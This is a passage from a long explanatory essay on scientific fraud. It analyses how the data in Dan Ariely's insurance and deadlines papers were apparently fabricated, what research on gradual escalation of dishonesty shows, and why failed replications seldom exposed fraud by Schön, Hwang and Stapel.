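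Even if the insurer had removed cars with very high mileage, that would not have flattened the rest of the distribution. Such a rule would also have made little sense, because the time between the two readings varied. It would have dropped a customer who drove 50,001 miles in three years and kept one who drove 49,998 in a single year. Mileage for all four cars has the same flat distribution and the same average of about 25,000 miles, although a household's fourth car presumably gets less use than its first.

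People who write down a large number by hand often round it. In the earlier readings, multiples of 100 and 1,000 were much more common than other numbers. In the readings from the experiment, they were about as common as expected by chance, at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. For real readings to show that pattern, thousands of customers would all have had to copy their odometers exactly, as some no doubt did.

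The fonts suggested how someone had made the file. Half of the earlier readings for the first car were in the typeface Calibri and half in Cambria, and the Calibri rows seemed to have near-duplicates in Cambria. This is easiest to see among the few customers who had four cars. Each of the 22 in Calibri had a Cambria twin whose earlier readings were higher for all four cars, by less than 1,000 miles each time. Someone who copied the rows and added a random number between 0 and 1,000 to each reading would produce this pattern, and the copied readings would be about 500 miles higher on average. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* sorted both halves by mileage and paired them, and found that the Cambria readings were higher by an average of 501 miles.

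| Readings for the first car | Customers | Many round numbers? | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reading, Calibri | 6,744 | Yes | Probably real |
| Earlier reading, Cambria | 6,744 | No | A Calibri reading plus a random number up to 1,000 |
| Reading from the experiment | 13,488 | No | The earlier reading plus a random number up to 50,000 |

None of this explains the difference between people who signed at the top and those who signed at the bottom, which somebody must have added. The re-analysis describes an easy way to do this in Excel: start with random distances up to 50,000 miles, then add 2,500 to half of the top group and subtract 2,500 from half of the bottom group, skipping any values that would go out of range. The averages would then be about 26,250 and 23,750, a difference close to the 2,428 miles in the actual file. The method would work, but this doesn't prove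 that anyone used it. Nobody has explained why the fabricator left a gap of 15,000 miles between the two groups' earlier readings.

The differences in the paper were calculated correctly from the readings, and the statistical test was reasonable, so a referee who checked only the calculations would have found little to object to.

### From The Hartford to the co-authors

All five authors accepted that the data were fabricated. Ariely had been the only author in touch with the insurer, so the bloggers saw three possible fabricators: Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the company.

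The posted file's properties list Ariely as its creator and Mazar as the last person to modify it, which alone doesn't show whether Mazar changed the mileages. But she forwarded the bloggers an email that Ariely had sent her on 16 February 2011, with an earlier version of the file attached. That version has the same number of rows, the same mileages and both fonts, and its properties list only Ariely. The mileages were therefore already false when Mazar received them. Gino, Shu and Bazerman aren't listed in either file's properties, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't handle the data, because the properties don't record anyone who edited a file between its creation and its last save.

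The emailed file also showed the opposite of the predicted effect, with people who signed at the bottom seeming more honest. When Mazar asked about this, Ariely replied that he had accidentally switched the two conditions while renaming them to be more descriptive, and he told her to switch them back. She did, and the result then supported the hypothesis.

This exchange is hard to reconcile with what Ariely told the bloggers in 2021. He wrote that the company had "collected, entered, merged and anonymized" the data, and that the authors analysed and posted the company's file. Aaron Charlton, a marketing professor quoted by the Duke Chronicle (2021), objected that nobody can mislabel data without touching it. Ariely told BuzzFeed News that he did not remember the exchange and had no emails from that time to check. The emails show that the file changed between the insurer and Mazar. They do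 not show that he invented mileages, since renaming a column is an ordinary step in preparing data, or which labels were right. The direction of the published result depended on Ariely's word, which nobody could verify without the company's own record of who got which form.

The dates are also hard to reconcile. The Hartford, the insurer that Ariely had privately named as his partner, said the project ran in 2007 and 2008. Ariely described the results in a lecture at Google in July 2008 and, with slightly different figures, in a 2009 essay for the Harvard Business Review. Yet the posted spreadsheet dates from February 2011. Ariely told BuzzFeed News that he thought the experiment was from 2010 or 2011, and could not remember whether the data had arrived as a spreadsheet or as text that he put into one. Pasting text into a new workbook would give the file a new creation date and his name,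 so neither proves tampering. But an earlier version of the results must have existed, and it would show whether the mileages were already false in 2008.

The insurer, The Hartford, also changed its account. When the scandal broke, it said only that it had taken no part in Ariely's analysis, according to Times Higher Education's *Famed Duke expert on human dishonesty suspected of fraud*. Days later it told BuzzFeed News that it had found traces of a small project with him in its archives but could not find the data. In July 2023 it told NPR that it had retrieved the data set it sent to Ariely. The company said the file covered only about 3,700 policies, compared with more than 13,000 in the paper, as Fountain reported in *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?* It said that some of the published data came from its records, but that someone had "manipulated" the data and "supplemented"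 it with fabricated data. Ariely replied, "Getting the data file was the extent of my involvement with the data."

If The Hartford is right, nobody there fabricated the data, and someone tampered with them after the handover, between 2007, at the earliest, and 16 February 2011. That would leave Ariely and the people around him. But the company has an interest in clearing itself, and NPR reported only its description of the file, not the file itself. The row counts also don't match, since copying each of 3,700 policies once would give 7,400 rows, far short of 13,488. Even the Calibri half, which looks genuine, has about 3,000 more policies than The Hartford says it supplied. Someone may have copied rows more than once or added real records from elsewhere, or the company may have found only part of what it sent. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* names the two records that could settle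 the matter, the insurer's own readings and the customers' completed forms, and says that apparently neither is available. It was published eight months after The Hartford told NPR that it had found its data.

Charlton also asked why an insurance company would invent data that supported an academic's hypothesis. The lack of an obvious motive is a reason to doubt that the company as an institution fabricated the data. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a single employee did, because an employee might have wanted to please a famous partner or finish a tedious job quickly.

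Duke University, where Ariely works, has said almost nothing. In 2021 Ariely said Duke's research integrity office had interviewed him and received access to his email. In January 2024 he told the Chronicle of Higher Education that a confidential investigation had concluded that he had not knowingly falsified the data but should have checked and preserved them more carefully. Ethier (2026), in *Data Colada Accuses Duke’s Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data*, notes that Duke has repeatedly declined to confirm this. If Ariely's summary is accurate, the investigators did not find enough evidence to show that he knowingly falsified the data. His summary does not cover whom else they considered or how much of his correspondence from 2008 to 2011 still existed.

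### How the deadlines data survived

Ariely wrote the 2002 paper with Klaus Wertenbroch, now at the business school INSEAD, using data that did not come through a company. The paper reported that people perform better with evenly spaced deadlines than with deadlines they choose themselves or a single one at the end.

The data survived outside Ariely's own records because a curious doctoral student, Kyle Hyndman, asked for them in March 2006. Wertenbroch did not have them and asked Ariely to share them. On 20 April three spreadsheets arrived from Ariely's address at MIT, each last saved by a user called "Dan Ariely". Hyndman passed them on to the Data Colada bloggers in 2023, a week after Gino had sued the bloggers for $25 million. The lawsuit kept them busy, so they took only a quick look at the files.

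Hyndman and his colleague Alberto Bisin meanwhile analysed the proofreading data themselves and included the results in their replication manuscript. In October 2024, at the journal's request, they asked Ariely for permission to publish a summary. Ariely refused, arguing among other things that the files might not be the actual data, and did not supply any others. A footnote, which Uri and colleagues quote, appeared in place of the summary.

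That argument can be tested against the published paper. The spreadsheets reproduce all nine averages and all nine standard errors in the paper's main figure on the proofreading experiment, as well as the results of the course experiment. If they are not the original data, somebody had by April 2006 made substitutes that matched the paper.

### The proofreading experiment

Sixty people each received three ten-page texts with 100 errors in each. They earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost a dollar for every day they were late. Twenty had a deadline each week, twenty chose their own deadlines, and twenty had to hand in everything by day 21. The group with weekly deadlines made 136.1 corrections on average, while the group with a single deadline made 71.1.

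That is a very large difference for such a mild treatment. The draft *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2024) calculates an F statistic of 19.08 for corrections. With three groups of 20, the deadlines therefore explain 2F/(2F + 57), or 40 per cent, of the variation. Everything else that affects proofreading, including skill, patience and spare time, accounts for only 60 per cent. The bloggers point out that the effect is larger than that of gender on height. As with Stapel's very large effects, the size of this one justified only a closer look at the individual scores.

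In the single-deadline group, 18 of the 20 participants had exactly the same number of corrections on all three texts as someone else in the group. Ynet reports that the other two groups did not show this pattern. Suppose that each score could take any of 10 values with equal probability and that a person's three scores were unrelated. Any two people would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching on all three texts. Twenty people form 190 pairs, so the group would have about 0.2 matching pairs on average. For 18 people to have a match, there must be at least nine such pairs.

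Real scores would match more often than this if good proofreaders did well on every text and poor ones did badly. But in this file a person's score on one text was almost unrelated to their scores on the others, which is itself strange. The replication found much stronger correlations. Participants also rated how much they liked the task and how interesting they found it. Most people would answer these two questions alike, but the original answers were almost unrelated. The estimates of how long participants had worked also lacked the rounding that is usual when people report numbers, as in the insurance data. Only 11.7 per cent gave a round number, compared with 85 per cent in the replication.

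Hyndman and Bisin had noticed other oddities. All 60 participants handed in all three texts, although the texts were computer-generated imitations of postmodern theory and very frustrating to read. After allowing for the type of deadline, people who reported spending longer on a text did not find more errors. Many participants also appeared to have lost money. The single-deadline group averaged 71 corrections, which earned $7.10 at 10 cents each, so anyone with that score who was more than a week late would have owed the experimenters money. Hyndman and Bisin asked Ariely and Wertenbroch about this in January 2014. Ariely replied that there had been no fee for taking part and that, as far as he remembered, the problem had never come up. Wertenbroch said he did not know the details because "Dan ran the studies at MIT".

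Uri and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an innocent explanation for all the anomalies. They believe someone "severely tampered with or fabricated" the data to get the desired result.

### The altered course grades

The other experiment compared two sections of an executive course at MIT. Students in one section had evenly spaced deadlines for three short papers, while the 49 students in the other chose their own. The section with fixed deadlines earned better grades. Among the students who chose their own deadlines, those who spread them out reportedly did better, which suggested that the timing itself mattered.

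The spreadsheet lists each student's marks for the short papers, participation, a final project, the exam and "B-Points", followed by a final grade. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) used linear regression to find out how the instructor had combined these marks. Linear regression finds the weights that best predict the final grade from the component marks. If the grade were a weighted sum of the marks, the regression would explain 100 per cent of the variation in final grades, but it explained only 56.5 per cent.

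There were several harmless explanations. The instructor might have adjusted grades at his discretion or used a more complicated formula, or someone might have scrambled some rows by accident. The two sections might also have used different weights, so the bloggers ran the regression separately for each. The fit was perfect in the section with fixed deadlines but not in the other. This made a more complicated formula unlikely for the course as a whole and narrowed the search to the 49 students in the other section.

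In that group, 13 final grades differed from what the component marks would produce, and 12 of those differences favored the paper's claim about spreading out deadlines. If each difference were equally likely to help or hurt the claim, at least 12 would help about once in 600 times. Ethier reports that the changes left the section's average exactly the same. Raising some grades and lowering others by the same total does this, and it creates a difference between students within the section without affecting the comparison with the other section.

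An old draft showed that someone had altered the grades during peer review, after the authors had already reported their main result. INSEAD's website still had this 2001 version, which the authors had posted while the journal was reviewing the paper. The bloggers could reproduce the draft's statistics only by undoing the 13 changes, and the published statistics only by keeping them. Wertenbroch had also saved the referees' comments from 2001. According to Retraction Watch, the bloggers concluded from these that "this falsified analysis" was the authors' response to a request from the referees.

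The draft also weakens the suggestion that the 2006 files are not the real data. Anyone who invented the course file later would have had to make it match the published paper and also match the earlier draft once 13 grades were changed back.

Some faults in these files are not signs of tampering. The column meant to show whether a student spread out the deadlines records whether the deadlines were early enough on average. A student who made all three papers due 70 days before the end of the course counts as having spread them out, but one who chose 28, 21 and 14 days does not. Some averages in the proofreading experiment also changed between the draft and the published paper, but the F statistics calculated from them stayed the same, so at least one version is wrong. The bloggers think the authors forgot to update the F statistics.

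### The two authors' statements

The bloggers sent their analysis to both authors and the journal's editor on 20 July 2026. Three days later Wertenbroch asked for a retraction, and Ariely agreed. The retraction notice of 2 September says the journal could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete.

In his statement, Wertenbroch calls the evidence of tampering convincing and says that "much or all of the data" are false. He ran an early pilot study in 1998–99 but says he neither collected nor analysed the data in the paper and never had them. He helped revise the manuscript during peer review, when someone changed the grades, so it matters whether he had access to the file. The bloggers believe he did not. In 2014, long before anyone accused either author, he told Hyndman and Bisin that Ariely had run the studies.

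In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledges "serious anomalies" in the data but says he lacks the records and memory to explain them. He did not reply to the bloggers' emails. In a video on 31 August, he said the data "cannot be trusted" and added, "I'm not sure how all of this happened." He said he would report back when he had worked it out.

### Proving who did it

A uniform distribution or a set of duplicated scores shows that numbers are false, but anyone who had the file could have fabricated them. Even a clear motive rules out few people, because assistants and students may also want an experiment to succeed. To identify who did it, investigators need records of the file's history that the suspect could not have changed.

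The most useful evidence is an independent copy of the data from an earlier stage. If it differs from a later copy, the change happened after the two separated, which clears everyone who handled only the earlier one. Stapel's investigators had some files from before and after he changed them, and Harvard had Gino's survey records. The Hartford's file could do the same for the insurance data if outside experts could examine it and confirm its date. No such copy has turned up for the proofreading experiment.

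Access logs come closer to identifying who changed the data, because they link a change to an account and a time. The log on Gino's laptop showed to the second when one spreadsheet replaced another. Qualtrics, the survey service she used, marks any answer that someone has edited on its server. In an unrelated case, Data Colada found no such marks and could rule out tampering on the server, but not fabrication before the answers reached it. Nobody has produced a log for either of Ariely's data sets. The name "Dan Ariely" in the file properties identifies only a user account, which an assistant could also have used.

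Dated originals, such as emailed attachments, old drafts and paper forms, help show when data were changed. Mazar's email did this for the insurance data, and the INSEAD draft did it for the course grades. A date can rule out people who had no access at that time, but it could not distinguish Ariely from an assistant who worked for him in 2001.

Some investigators had other ways of establishing responsibility. Stapel confessed, Schön had worked alone, and Korean prosecutors could question everyone in Hwang's laboratory. In Ariely's case, the public evidence for both papers only narrows responsibility to a small group of people who had access to the data, though Duke may know more than it has said.

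The two papers have some bearing on each other because Ariely is the only person publicly known to have handled both data sets. An insurance employee could not have altered grades at MIT, and none of Ariely's co-authors worked on both papers. This makes it harder to blame someone else for both, since that would require either two unconnected fabricators or one unidentified person who worked with him on both. The evidence is still circumstantial. Ariely says he has run hundreds of experiments since the deadlines study, and a researcher who leaves data collection to others could have received false data more than once. Journals have also attached warnings to two more of his papers, from 2004 and 2008, but those concern unclear statistics and doubtful replicability, so they are not evidence of who invented these data.

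## Whether small shortcuts grew into fabrication: confessions, experiments and surveys

Comparing data files can show what someone changed in a paper, but not how that person came to do it. A common explanation is that fabricators start small, leaving out a participant whose data don't fit, then later alter a few numbers and eventually invent whole experiments. If that is right, universities could prevent some frauds by being stricter about small shortcuts.

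### The slope and its rivals

*How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* defines the moral slippery slope as a pattern in which people who have acted unethically "tend to repeat and escalate such behavior". A thief who steals more each year only because his debts are growing fits this definition. The stronger escalation claim is that each small breach makes the next, larger one easier. If so, small breaches lead a researcher to commit a large fraud they would otherwise not have committed, even if the rewards and the risk of exposure stay the same. Guilt might fade with repetition, or the excuses for a small breach might stretch to cover a bigger one. Psychologists call making such excuses moral disengagement.

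A rival account is that some people are willing to fabricate from the start. Their early frauds may be few or small only because doctoral students have few data sets to falsify.

Fabrication might also grow because it succeeds. A celebrated result creates demand for more, and each unnoticed fake makes the next one seem safer. Suppose someone initially considers every probability that a fabricated paper will be exposed, from 0 to 100 per cent, equally plausible. After n fabricated papers that nobody has questioned, they should estimate the next one's chance of exposure at 1/(n + 2). That is 50 per cent before the first paper, about 8 per cent after ten, and under 2 per cent after 55, the number of fraudulent publications in Stapel's case. As the estimate fell, fabrication would become more tempting even if the person felt as guilty as ever.

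| Account | What the earliest suspect work should look like | What makes the fabrication grow |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Small changes to real data | The earlier breaches themselves |
| Willing from the start | Much like the later work | More opportunities |
| Success and demand | Could be small or large | Bigger rewards and less fear of exposure |

### What Stapel and Schön's biographer describe

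In *Faking Science*, the English version of his memoir *Ontsporing* ("Derailment"), Stapel (2014) describes his career as a car crash that began with "this one tiny little shortcut". He writes that he then found himself in the wrong lane more and more often, until he was no longer on the road at all. The encyclopedia entry *Diederik Stapel* mentions a scene from the book in which he sits alone in his office and changes "an unexpected 2 into a 4".

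*A review of "Derailment", Diederik Stapel's autobiography* (2016) asks why anyone should take an admitted liar's account seriously, and points out that outright fraud is rare. First-hand accounts of it are therefore rare too, which makes this one useful. But Stapel had reasons to describe his fraud as a gradual slide. That version replaces one decision to deceive with many small ones, none of which seems monstrous, and the image of a car leaving the road makes the later frauds sound like a loss of control.

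His profession may also have shaped the story. In his foreword he mentions research showing that writing about a bad experience helps people recover from it, and he very probably knew his field's theories of gradual moral decline. He may have come to remember his own past as a gradual decline. He kept up the deception almost to the end. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Derailed*, the book opens with him driving to the supposed sites of his studies and trying to straighten out his story. He himself calls the book a "personal, selective, biased story".

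The committees' findings neither confirm nor refute his account. If, as he remembers, all he did in Amsterdam was present his data in their best light, he did move from questionable research practices to inventing data. But if the Amsterdam committee's suspicions are right, he was committing fraud near the start of his career. Later he altered real data in some studies and made up others entirely, so he did not simply replace the milder method with the more serious one.

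In the journalist Eugenie Reich's reconstruction, *Plastic Fantastic* (2009), Schön started gradually, by adjusting real measurements. He gave the Bell Labs panel a similar defence, but he had an obvious interest in doing so, and nobody could check it without raw data. He had already replaced some measurements with a mathematical function before his output surged in 2001. The surge shows that he fabricated more, but not necessarily that the fabrication became more serious, and the praise he was receiving could explain it as well as a gradual slide from small shortcuts could. His doctoral work would provide the most useful evidence, but the panel did not investigate it.

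### Cases without a visible slope

Hwang's first suspect paper already contained fabricated DNA data, and the Seoul committee reported no earlier, smaller alterations. His second paper was more ambitious, but he submitted it soon after contamination destroyed several of his cultures. The timing looks more like a response to pressure than a growing habit.

Gino and Ariely deny fabricating data, so the only evidence is in the files. Earlier versions of the data from three experiments in Gino's papers show how much changed: 18 per cent of participants' counts in the 2010 t-shirt experiment, 52 per cent of responses in the 2010 tax-form experiment, and the answers of 28 per cent of participants in the 2020 networking study. These percentages do not measure quite the same thing, but they did not rise steadily, whoever made the changes. In Ariely's 2002 deadlines study, someone altered 13 grades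 to produce an analysis referees had asked for, which fits the demand account.

However, the files cannot rule out that small shortcuts grew into fabrication, because data sleuths notice large anomalies, and a researcher's first small alteration is the least likely to leave a trace or attract attention.

### Getting used to other people's cheating

In an experiment, researchers can offer some people small temptations first and others a large one straight away, then compare the two groups. Gino and Ariely each co-wrote one of the main papers of this kind.

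In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money was inside. Participants earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved. If an approved estimate was off by more than 10 per cent, they had a 1 in 10 chance of a $5 fine. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates jumped from about $10 to $14 in the eleventh round, while for the others they rose by about 40 cents a round. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same $14 estimates. The group that had seen a gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, and the other group approved 24 per cent. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents but cost an average of 50 cents in fines, so participants had little financial reason to approve one.

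These participants were judging what they took to be other people's exaggerations, so the experiment tests how observers, not cheats, get used to misconduct. A second study, with 74 people, suggests that part of the effect was an honest mistake, because participants had partly come to believe the inflated figures. After judging several estimates, they made their own and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise put the $10 jars at $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group.

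The second study also contains a small statistical error. Its test comparing approval rates is based on 200 judgements, but 74 people judging two jars each make only 148. Recalculating with 148 lowers the chi-squared statistic from 24.1 to about 18, which is still highly significant.

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025, he wrote on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a web page about where the paper's data came from, that a direct replication he took part in did not confirm the original results of a representative study. He added that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. The failed replication leaves little reason to rely on the 2009 data, though it does not show that anyone fabricated them.

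### Whether small cheating leads to larger cheating

In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez, Deirdre Snyder and Michael Christian studied the people doing the cheating. Neither Gino nor Ariely worked on it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of the four experiments. In it, 73 students solved maths problems in three rounds, marked their own answers and took their pay from an envelope. Hidden codes let the researchers check the scores afterwards. One group earned $2.50 per correct answer in every round. Another earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third earned 25 cents, then $1, then $2.50. The students whose pay rose in steps cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

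The group on constant pay is the most informative. Those students also had two rounds to discover that nobody was checking, and each false answer earned them more. If people cheat more only because they learn they can get away with it, this group should have cheated at least as much as the one whose pay rose gradually. It cheated less, which suggests that a small first temptation draws in some people who would resist a large one. But with about 24 students per group, a few determined cheats could have greatly affected the result.

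In 2016, Ariely published a brain-imaging study with Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro and Tali Sharot. Participants advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. Their exaggerations grew over 60 rounds when overstating the amount benefited the adviser, but not when it cost the adviser money. Activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, weakened as the lies continued, and the researchers concluded that people adapt emotionally to their own dishonesty. Ariely's part in the 2002 and 2012 papers is a reason to repeat this study independently, but it is not evidence against the study's data.

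A rising average does not prove that anyone became dishonest gradually. If 60 people all started honest and one switched to constant cheating in each of 60 rounds, the group's average dishonesty would rise in a straight line, although no individual passed through a middle stage. Even a line fitted to one person's answers would slope upwards if that person switched suddenly from honesty to cheating.

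Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, looked for such switches. In their first experiment, 36 students repeatedly said which side of a line had more dots. Answering "right" paid 5 cents and answering "left" paid half a cent, whichever was true. By the end, 19 of the 36 were giving the better-paid answer every time, having started somewhere between the 3rd trial and the 89th. But the test for "continuous" cheating covered only the final tenth of the trials where lying paid more, about five of them. Someone who lied on 90 per cent of such trials throughout would have a 59 per cent chance of lying on all five, without having changed their behaviour. In two later experiments, some people counted as having switched on the first trial.

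Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed earlier studies, including a version of Welsh's experiment with 92 people. When opportunities to cheat increased gradually, 26.1 per cent of people became continuous cheats, compared with 6.5 per cent when the opportunities came abruptly at the end. If the groups were equal, that is 12 people against 3. Reeck and Ariely attribute the difference to moral disengagement, which Welsh's team had measured with a questionnaire shortly before the end. But everyone they classified as a continuous cheat had already started cheating by then, so the disengagement may have followed the cheating instead of causing it.

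Their reanalysis of 25 participants from the Garrett study fits the reward account better. In rounds where lying helped both the adviser and the partner, 72 per cent of participants ended up cheating continuously. Where it helped the adviser and harmed the partner, 52 per cent did, and where it cost the adviser money, only 8 per cent did. These were the same people in different rounds, so if earlier lies had permanently weakened their consciences, who gained or lost from the lie should have made less difference.

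In another of their experiments, a small change in what people saw reduced the cheating. Of 40 people who saw a running total of their earnings, 18 became continuous cheats, compared with 4 of the 39 who saw how often they had chosen each side. The tally of choices may have reminded people of their own behaviour, or made them worry that the experimenters would notice the imbalance. The continuous cheats rated their own behaviour as less ethical than the others rated theirs, so they had not convinced themselves that they were honest.

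### Experiments that found no slope

Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, asked people to roll a die in private and report the number, promising more money for higher numbers. Honest reports would average about 3.5. In the first experiment, 40 people reported an average of 3.82 in the first half of 90 rolls and 3.70 in the second. If liars always claimed a six, they faked about 13 per cent of the rolls in the first half and 8 per cent in the second. The decline was not quite statistically significant, but there was no sign that lying increased, although the averages were far enough below six that it could have.

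The Garrett study had paid people for one randomly chosen round, so Reis and colleagues included that payment method in a second experiment with 46 people. Lying still did not increase significantly. The experiment differed from Garrett's in that participants also had to memorise strings of letters, and the die limited how far they could exaggerate. Still, the result suggests that escalation is not a general feature of repeated lying.

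*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reported four experiments on bribery that found the opposite of a slippery slope. Participants were more likely to commit severe corruption if they got the chance straight away than if they had first engaged in minor corruption. Neither the size of the payoffs nor people's opinions of the acts explained the difference.

The effect may also depend on the person. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* found that making excuses for past misconduct encouraged more of it mainly among people who cared less about being moral, although its first two studies used imaginary situations. After seven large preregistered studies, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* concluded that effects across dishonesty research are probably smaller than decades of papers have reported.

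### What researchers admit in surveys

Daniele Fanelli pooled earlier surveys in 2009 and found that about 2 per cent of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. Up to a third admitted other questionable practices. For a 2012 paper, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 American psychologists. On an ordinary questionnaire, 0.6 per cent admitted falsifying data. Among those told that honest answers would increase a donation to charity, 1.7 per cent admitted it. Well over half admitted leaving some measured outcomes out of a paper.

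The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, which Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues published in 2022, produced higher figures. They estimated from the answers of 6,813 researchers that 4.3 per cent had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2 per cent had falsified them. About 51 per cent frequently used at least one questionable research practice. Chance determined some of the answers about fabrication and falsification, so no individual "yes" incriminated anyone. This encourages honesty, but people who misunderstand the instructions add false admissions, and even a few of those distort the estimate when the true rate is low.

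John and her colleagues also found that psychologists who admitted a rare practice had usually engaged in the common ones too. This pattern would appear if small shortcuts led to worse ones, but also if some researchers had lower standards than others. Suppose that 10 per cent of researchers have low standards, and that 80 per cent of them take shortcuts and 20 per cent fabricate. Among everyone else, 30 per cent take shortcuts and 1 per cent fabricate. Within each group, the two behaviours are unrelated. Fabrication would then be more than three times as common among researchers who take shortcuts (5.3 per cent) as among those who do not (1.6 per cent), even though no shortcut led to fabrication.

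Pressure to publish could also cause both shortcuts and fabrication, and people who admit to one may be more willing to admit to the other. These surveys do not establish which came first, so the fabrication may have preceded the shortcuts. Testing the order would require following the same researchers for years.

The Dutch figures limit how often shortcuts could have led to fabrication. Even if everyone who fabricated data also frequently used questionable practices, about 11 in 12 frequent users of those practices had not fabricated anything in the same three years. Shortcuts are therefore a poor way to identify fabricators, but they do enough damage to justify stopping them anyway.

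### The version that survives

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that small shortcuts grow into fabrication. When the same temptation keeps returning and nobody intervenes, some people go from cheating occasionally to cheating routinely, and a few who would have refused to start with a large breach may start with a small one. The evidence does not show that each breach generally leads to a bigger one, or that most fabricators began with minor shortcuts. The support for those ideas in the five cases is mainly Stapel's own word and a reconstruction of Schön's early work that nobody can check against raw data. The records do repeatedly show false data appearing when journal editors or admiring researchers in the field wanted a result, or when a deadline required one.

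## Why failed replications rarely exposed fabrication

Many people try to repeat a result that is widely wanted. Physicists failed to reproduce Schön's devices, and psychologists and economists failed to reproduce experiments from both of Ariely's retracted papers, one of which he wrote with Gino. Yet a failed replication alone did not start a misconduct investigation in any of the five cases. Scientists can explain a failed replication in many ways that don't involve fraud, and they usually did so in these cases.

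### Schön's films

*For whom the Bell tolls?* (Farrar, 2002) reports that many laboratories, particularly in Japan and the United States, tried to reproduce Schön's effects and never succeeded. Laurence Eaves, a physicist at Nottingham, said many laboratories had the equipment, yet the Bell Labs group "seemed to have a magic touch". John Singleton at Oxford tried to obtain one of the devices to test but could not.

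Most of the devices needed very pure crystals and a very strong insulating film. Kloc shared his crystals with groups around the world, so the film was the main obstacle. Schön deposited it on the machine in Konstanz. Physics Today reported an estimate that superconductivity would require fields of up to 80 million volts per centimetre. Arthur Ramirez's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, trying to reproduce the results, could reach only about 15 million before its films broke down. That gave the group less than a fifth of the surface charge it needed. Its failure to find superconductivity therefore didn't contradict Schön's claim, which was about conditions that nobody else could create.

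Schön's own figures also made failure look normal. In his unpublished manuscript on the films, they broke down at an average of 23 million volts per centimetre, so very few would have survived 80 million. A rival who ruined one film after another was getting roughly the results to be expected from those figures.

Some of the reported effects did not need such high fields, so failures to reproduce them were harder to excuse. But people new to the technique tended to blame themselves. "Our devices just didn't act like their devices," Natelson, who had moved to Rice University, told the American Physical Society. He had also reminded himself that he was "a neophyte at this". Ramirez, a former Bell Labs researcher, pointed out that the group there had spent years building its expertise. By July 2002 he had made a carbon-60 crystal conduct roughly like a metal, and Physics Today described him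 as on the right track. After this partial success, it seemed that the rest might follow with practice.

In April 2002, before the accusations became public, Schön told a conference that for some months he had been unable to make the remarkable devices on the Konstanz machine himself. Other researchers therefore had little reason to expect that they could make them.

Critics also had trouble getting their objections published. In December 2001 Paul Solomon of IBM and colleagues wrote to *Nature* questioning the scientific reasoning in one of Schön's papers. The journal told him it did not disagree with his points but would not publish the letter. Its physical sciences editor told Farrar that a referee had thought the letter added little to the discussion.

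### Hwang's eggs

Rivals who had not repeated Hwang's 2004 result could say they lacked his supply of human eggs. He reported one cell line from 242 eggs. Suppose each egg had an independent 1 in 242 chance of producing a line. A team with 100 eggs would then get no cell line 66 per cent of the time, even if the method worked as described.

The 2005 paper was much easier to test, because it claimed 11 lines from 185 eggs. At that rate, a team with 100 eggs would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of producing none, so a failure would have been good evidence against the claim. But the claim stood for only about seven months, which gave others little time to find donors and learn the technique. The people who exposed Hwang needed no eggs, because they worked from existing cells and published pictures.

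### Stapel's unpublished failures

Nobody knows how many psychologists tried and failed to replicate Stapel's experiments. BioEdge, citing the Levelt report, says that researchers seldom reproduced one another's results because they were far more interested in startling new ones. The blog Replication Index argues that experts in social psychology knew of failed replications in their own and their colleagues' laboratories that outsiders never heard about, though this claim is about the field in general rather than Stapel's studies.

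His doctoral students came closest to checking his results privately. Some of them ran unpublished experiments with real participants, but these did not necessarily repeat his, so they could not refute his results. Only someone who saw both sets of results could have noticed how much weaker real effects were.

Even a direct repeat would often have been too small to convince. The average effect in the Tilburg students' survey was 0.69 standard deviations. With 20 people in each of two groups, a test at the usual 5 per cent threshold misses a real effect of that size more than four times in ten. A psychologist who found no effect in 40 people could reasonably have blamed bad luck and moved on.

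### How little a failure proves

A calculation shows how far a failed replication should raise suspicion of fabrication. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any field. Suppose 2 per cent of findings are fabricated, 50 per cent are honest and true, and 48 per cent are honest but false. Suppose also that replications fail for 95 per cent of both the fabricated and the honest but false findings, and for 20 per cent of the true ones.

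| Kind of finding | Out of 1,000 findings | Share that fail to replicate | Failed replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Honest and true | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Honest but false | 480 | 95% | 456 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 575 |

Of the 575 findings that fail, 19 are fabricated, so one failure raises the chance of fabrication only from 2 per cent to about 3.3 per cent. If further attempts fail independently, a second failure raises it to 3.8 per cent, and no number of failures can raise it above 4 per cent. Repeated failures rule out the true findings, but they cannot distinguish the 20 fabricated findings from the 480 honest mistakes.

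Duplicated data can be strong evidence of fabrication. Suppose a pattern of duplication appears in half of all fabricated papers but in only 1 in 2,000 honest ones. If 20 of the 1,000 findings are fabricated, about 10 fabricated papers would show the pattern, along with an average of 0.5 honest ones. Finding the pattern in a paper would therefore raise the chance that it was fabricated from 2 per cent to about 95 per cent.

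The assumption that more than half of all replications fail is plausible. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large project that found similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Anyone who treated a failed replication as a sign of fraud would have to suspect about half of the findings in these fields.

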